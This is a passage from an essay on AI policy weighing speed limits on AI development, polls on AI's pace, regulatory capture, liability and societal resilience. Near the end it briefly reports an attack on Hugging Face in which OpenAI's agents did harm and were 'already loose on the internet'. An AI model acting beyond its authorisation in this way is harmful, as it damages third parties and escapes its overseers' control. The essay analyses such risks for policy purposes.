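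How much a check would help foreign rivals depends on how long it delays American companies. Reporting an accident within 15 days would hardly slow a company, but Amodei's proposed speed limit, a wait of 60 to 90 days, might. If American companies were six months ahead and lost two or three months with each generation while their rivals never paused, the lead would disappear after two or three generations. A long wait would therefore be much safer as part of an international agreement. Altman told Fortune that the United States and China should cooperate on safety rules while they compete.

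Some checks would protect the country's lead. If spies steal a company's models, its rivals can skip part of their own research, so a law that made the company improve its security could help the country stay ahead even if the work took a few months.

Most Americans do not seem to share Trump's priorities. The five national polls Hendrix collected used different questions, but in each, a majority thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to slow down or stop.

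| Poll, 2026 | What the majority said | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59%: the use of AI is moving too quickly | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | 55%: companies should slow down or stop | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, September | 77%: companies should slow down or stop until someone can evaluate safety | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, September | 64%: AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
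| The Economist/YouGov, October | 71%: AI is advancing too quickly | 82% | 59% |

The wording probably explains much of the gap between Quinnipiac's 77 percent and CBS's 55 percent, since Quinnipiac asked about a slowdown with a purpose and an end, while CBS asked only about speed. The Fox News poll shows that many people were uneasy before the summer's incidents.

These questions were about pace, so the answers do not show whom people trust. Someone who wants companies to wait "until their safety can be evaluated", in Quinnipiac's words, might want a federal agency to do the evaluating, or might trust the government even less than the companies. The polls suggest that the public supports slowing down, but they do not show support for any particular way of deciding when to speed up again.

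### Rules that protect incumbents

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Axios reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, used the phrase about Amodei's November plan. In October, Sacks had made a more specific complaint about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The draft treated models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as frontier models. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

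He has a point about fixed thresholds. More companies will cross them as computing gets cheaper, and compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. In a hypothetical case, a $5 million audit would take 0.01 percent of annual revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, but 10 percent at one that earns $50 million. Toner and McCauley had warned in 2024 about rules that keep newcomers out.

Lawmakers can address much of this by limiting the main duties to very large companies, as California did with its $500 million revenue test. Sacks's concession suggests that he might accept some such rules. His objection is much stronger against a badly set threshold than against rules that bind only the few leading companies.

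Sacks has extensive investments in AI and has steered policy to the industry's benefit, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). His interests do not make him wrong about the threshold, just as Anthropic's do not make Amodei wrong about the danger. Not all incumbents want regulation. Yildirim reported that Leading the Future, the super PAC that Brockman helped fund, has spent tens of millions of dollars campaigning against stricter rules.

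Sacks thinks developers are responsible for making their technology safe and that fear of AI is "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He wants to hold them accountable through product liability rather than a system of government approval, as Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). This is close to the plan Toner warned about, except that a court could make the company pay for harm afterwards.

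### Present harms and ordinary liability

Some fierce critics of the industry also prefer liability, but for different reasons. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who won a 2026 Right Livelihood Award for her work on the industry's harms, told Goodman that executives advertise their products as "superintelligent" when they should be discussing faulty and unreliable systems. She thinks that warnings of human extinction are overblown and that the companies are lobbying for self-regulation to avoid being held "liable through existing laws".

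Others object to how much attention the executives get. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues that it suits executives when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of regulation. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons, while the executives grow very rich.

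Aronoff's criticism is partly consistent with Toner's argument, since Toner also wants people to make rules instead of judging leaders. But it applies to much of the interest in Toner herself. Lennard identifies a real gap, because an evaluator inside Anthropic can learn a lot about its models but can't learn how a data centre affects a town's water supply.

Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls the executives' warnings a "misdirection play". He argues that by demanding national and even global rules, which would take years, the executives draw attention away from the stricter testing they could impose on themselves at once. If Amodei believes companies must slow down, Barrett writes, he should slow down his own. Barrett would first address dangers people already face, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and fraud, partly to prepare for more drastic measures later. But he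 does not expect the companies to restrain themselves, so he too asks Congress to act.

Alexander (2026) answers the charge of insincerity in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He points out that several AI leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted society to give safety research more priority.

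This is good evidence that the fear is not just marketing, but weaker evidence that the fear is correct, because researchers have no track record of predicting such events. A sincere warning can still draw attention away from other harms, or lead to a law that happens to help the company that issued the warning.

Both sides understate the value of liability. Judges and juries are an outside check because no chief executive appoints them. Toner has asked Congress to clarify who is liable for harm from AI. New European rules on strict product liability take effect on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

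Courts mostly act after somebody has suffered a loss, though. The false tip in Philadelphia was a useful warning, but it did almost no damage, so there was little to sue over. The European rules compensate individuals, so they would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

Liability also becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible disaster grows. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is about $10 billion. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but no payment would help if the disaster killed everyone.

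### Making mistakes easier to survive

Perhaps the third step of Toner's argument deserves more attention than the fourth. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour a broad set of defences and think societal resilience, the most neglected of them, "must become central". In the worked example, the leader would still have a 40 percent chance of making an error over ten decisions, but any error would do less damage.

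Their view builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but are not a separate species. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They criticise AI executives for ignoring this, and some of the industry's strongest critics for sharing the executives' assumption and focusing on slowing AI down.

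Resilience is consistent with Toner's argument because it does not depend on any one leader. Thousands of hospitals, banks and power companies can each improve their own defences. Resilience also resembles her proposal for using an adaptation buffer. The Hugging Face attack gives the approach some support, since the victim noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did.

In the same attack, OpenAI's agents could do harm without any organisation first adopting them. Slow adoption may delay AI's effects on medicine or law by years, but it offers much less protection against a system that is already loose on the internet.

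The disagreement therefore depends partly on how soon AI can improve itself without much human help. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents produced. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic was on well-specified tasks, so both results could be right. If the gap lasts, society has longer to prepare. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

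A power company cannot prepare for a method of attack that only an AI company's leaders know about, so even a resilient society would need some way of finding out what those leaders know.
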